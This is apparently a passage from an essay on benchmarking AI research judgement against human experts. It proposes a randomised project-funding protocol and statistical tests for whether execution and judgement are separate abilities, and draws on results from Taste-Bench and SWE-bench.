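Suppose a model makes five proposals worth 40 points on average and picks one worth 42, while an expert makes five worth 30 on average and picks one worth 45. The model's proposals are better on average, but its choice gains only 2 points over that average, compared with 15 for the expert. *rTaste* found a pattern like the model's, with many good proposals and little gain from ranking them.

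Fixing the goal in advance leaves out even more. Organisers could instead give participants a broad aim, such as making hospital care safer, and let them choose whether to work on infections, wrong doses or falls. To compare fewer infections with fewer falls, the organisers could publish several sets of weights before the test and calculate the results under each. If experts win under one set and the model wins under another, the disagreement is about values, and the test can't show whose judgement is better.

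### A protocol

The following design combines these remedies. The numbers are invented, but they show the scale needed.

1. An organisation with a broad research aim collects 400 unpublished candidate projects, half from experts and half from models. Each would take the same amount of money and about a month. An editor rewrites them all in the same format.
2. A panel rates how much each project would matter if it succeeded. The organisers publish the measures of success and the weights before anyone chooses.
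3. Twenty paid experts and five models get the same documents, the same time and a budget for 100 projects. The experts work without AI. Each participant registers which projects to fund, how likely each is to succeed, and which early results would be a reason to stop.
4. The organisers draw 200 projects by lot. Projects that participants disagree about have a higher chance, but every project has some chance, including those that everyone rejected.
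5. One common team carries out the 200 projects without knowing who funded them.
6. After two weeks, all participants see the same interim results and can move their remaining money. The team finishes every project anyway, so the organisers learn whether stopping it would have been right.
7. Assessors who don't know who funded a project score it when it ends and again two years later.

The draw in step 4 lets the organisers estimate the value of a participant's whole selection, including the projects that nobody carried out:

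estimated value = Σ vⱼ / πⱼ

The sum covers every project j that the participant funded and the team completed, where vⱼ is the project's value and πⱼ is its chance of being drawn. A project with a one-in-four chance counts four times, because it represents itself and about three similar projects that weren't drawn.

Including the rejected projects matters because a participant's success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for the whole list. Suppose a participant funds 20 of 100 projects and eight succeed, a rate of 40%. If 35 of the 80 rejected projects would also have succeeded, the rate for the whole list is 43%, so the participant did slightly worse than picking at random.

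Even 200 projects allow only a rough comparison between two participants, because the projects on which they agree can't show whose judgement is better. If they disagree about 80 of the 200, the test has 80% power to detect a difference only if one of them is right in about 65% of those cases. Comparing the average expert with the average model would be more precise, but both averages would still depend on the same 200 outcomes.

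Small experiments are much cheaper than large projects. Kanke's 415 experiments cost about $1,600 to propose, run and repeat, so an organisation could run thousands. But good judgement about a 45-minute experiment may not carry over to a project that lasts a year. An organisation could run many small experiments to measure judgement precisely, and a few large projects to check whether the same participants do well on both.

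With one common team, the protocol measures only judgement. To fill in all four conditions, a team of people and a team of agents would separately carry out the same subset of projects, each with the same budget. This subset might have to be small because skilled people are expensive.

### Results that would refute the claim

If the human team did as well as the agents on the same projects with the same time and money, the claim that AI exceeds people at execution would be false for this kind of work, regardless of who had chosen the projects. If the agents won only because they were allowed many more attempts, the organisers should report that as an advantage of speed or cost.

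The claim that AI is below people at strategic judgement would fail if the models' selections were worth at least as much as the experts'. The lack of a statistically significant difference wouldn't establish this. The organisers should decide in advance how far behind the experts the models would have to be for the gap to matter, say 5 points. If the 95% confidence interval for the models' average minus the experts' ran from −2 to +9, the test would rule out a gap that large. An interval from −12 to +9 would leave the question open. If the models matched the experts in the initial choice but did worse after the interim results, the claim would narrow to decisions about when to change course or stop.

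Testing whether execution and judgement are different abilities requires scores from many models, not just the best one. The usual check, described in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), is that a test's scores should correlate with scores on tests of related abilities (convergent evidence) but not with those on tests of unrelated ones (discriminant evidence). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. If judgement is a separate ability, scores on two good tests of judgement should correlate more strongly with each other than either set does with scores on a coding test.

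Pan and colleagues compared 11 models' scores on Taste-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. The correlation between the scores was 0.63 overall and 0.37 when only Taste-Bench's software decisions were counted. The four best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 4 points of each other on that test but almost 11 points apart on Taste-Bench. With only 11 models, this is weak evidence that the tests measure separate abilities. The 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about 0.05 to 0.89.

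Noise in the tests also lowers a correlation. The usual correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the shares of the variation in their scores that aren't noise. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, two abilities that always rose and fell together would show a correlation of only 0.75. If the correlation across 40 or more varied models came close to 1 after this correction, the claim of separate abilities would be wrong, even if every model judged worse than people.

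Training offers a more direct test. Pan and colleagues trained a small model on decisions whose outcomes were known, and its score on decisions from unfamiliar tasks rose from 30% to 48%. An untrained copy did the coding, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model also became better at execution. If training on judgement improved only judgement, and training on execution improved only execution, that would be much stronger evidence for two separate abilities than any correlation. If training on either one improved both equally, that would be evidence against that claim.
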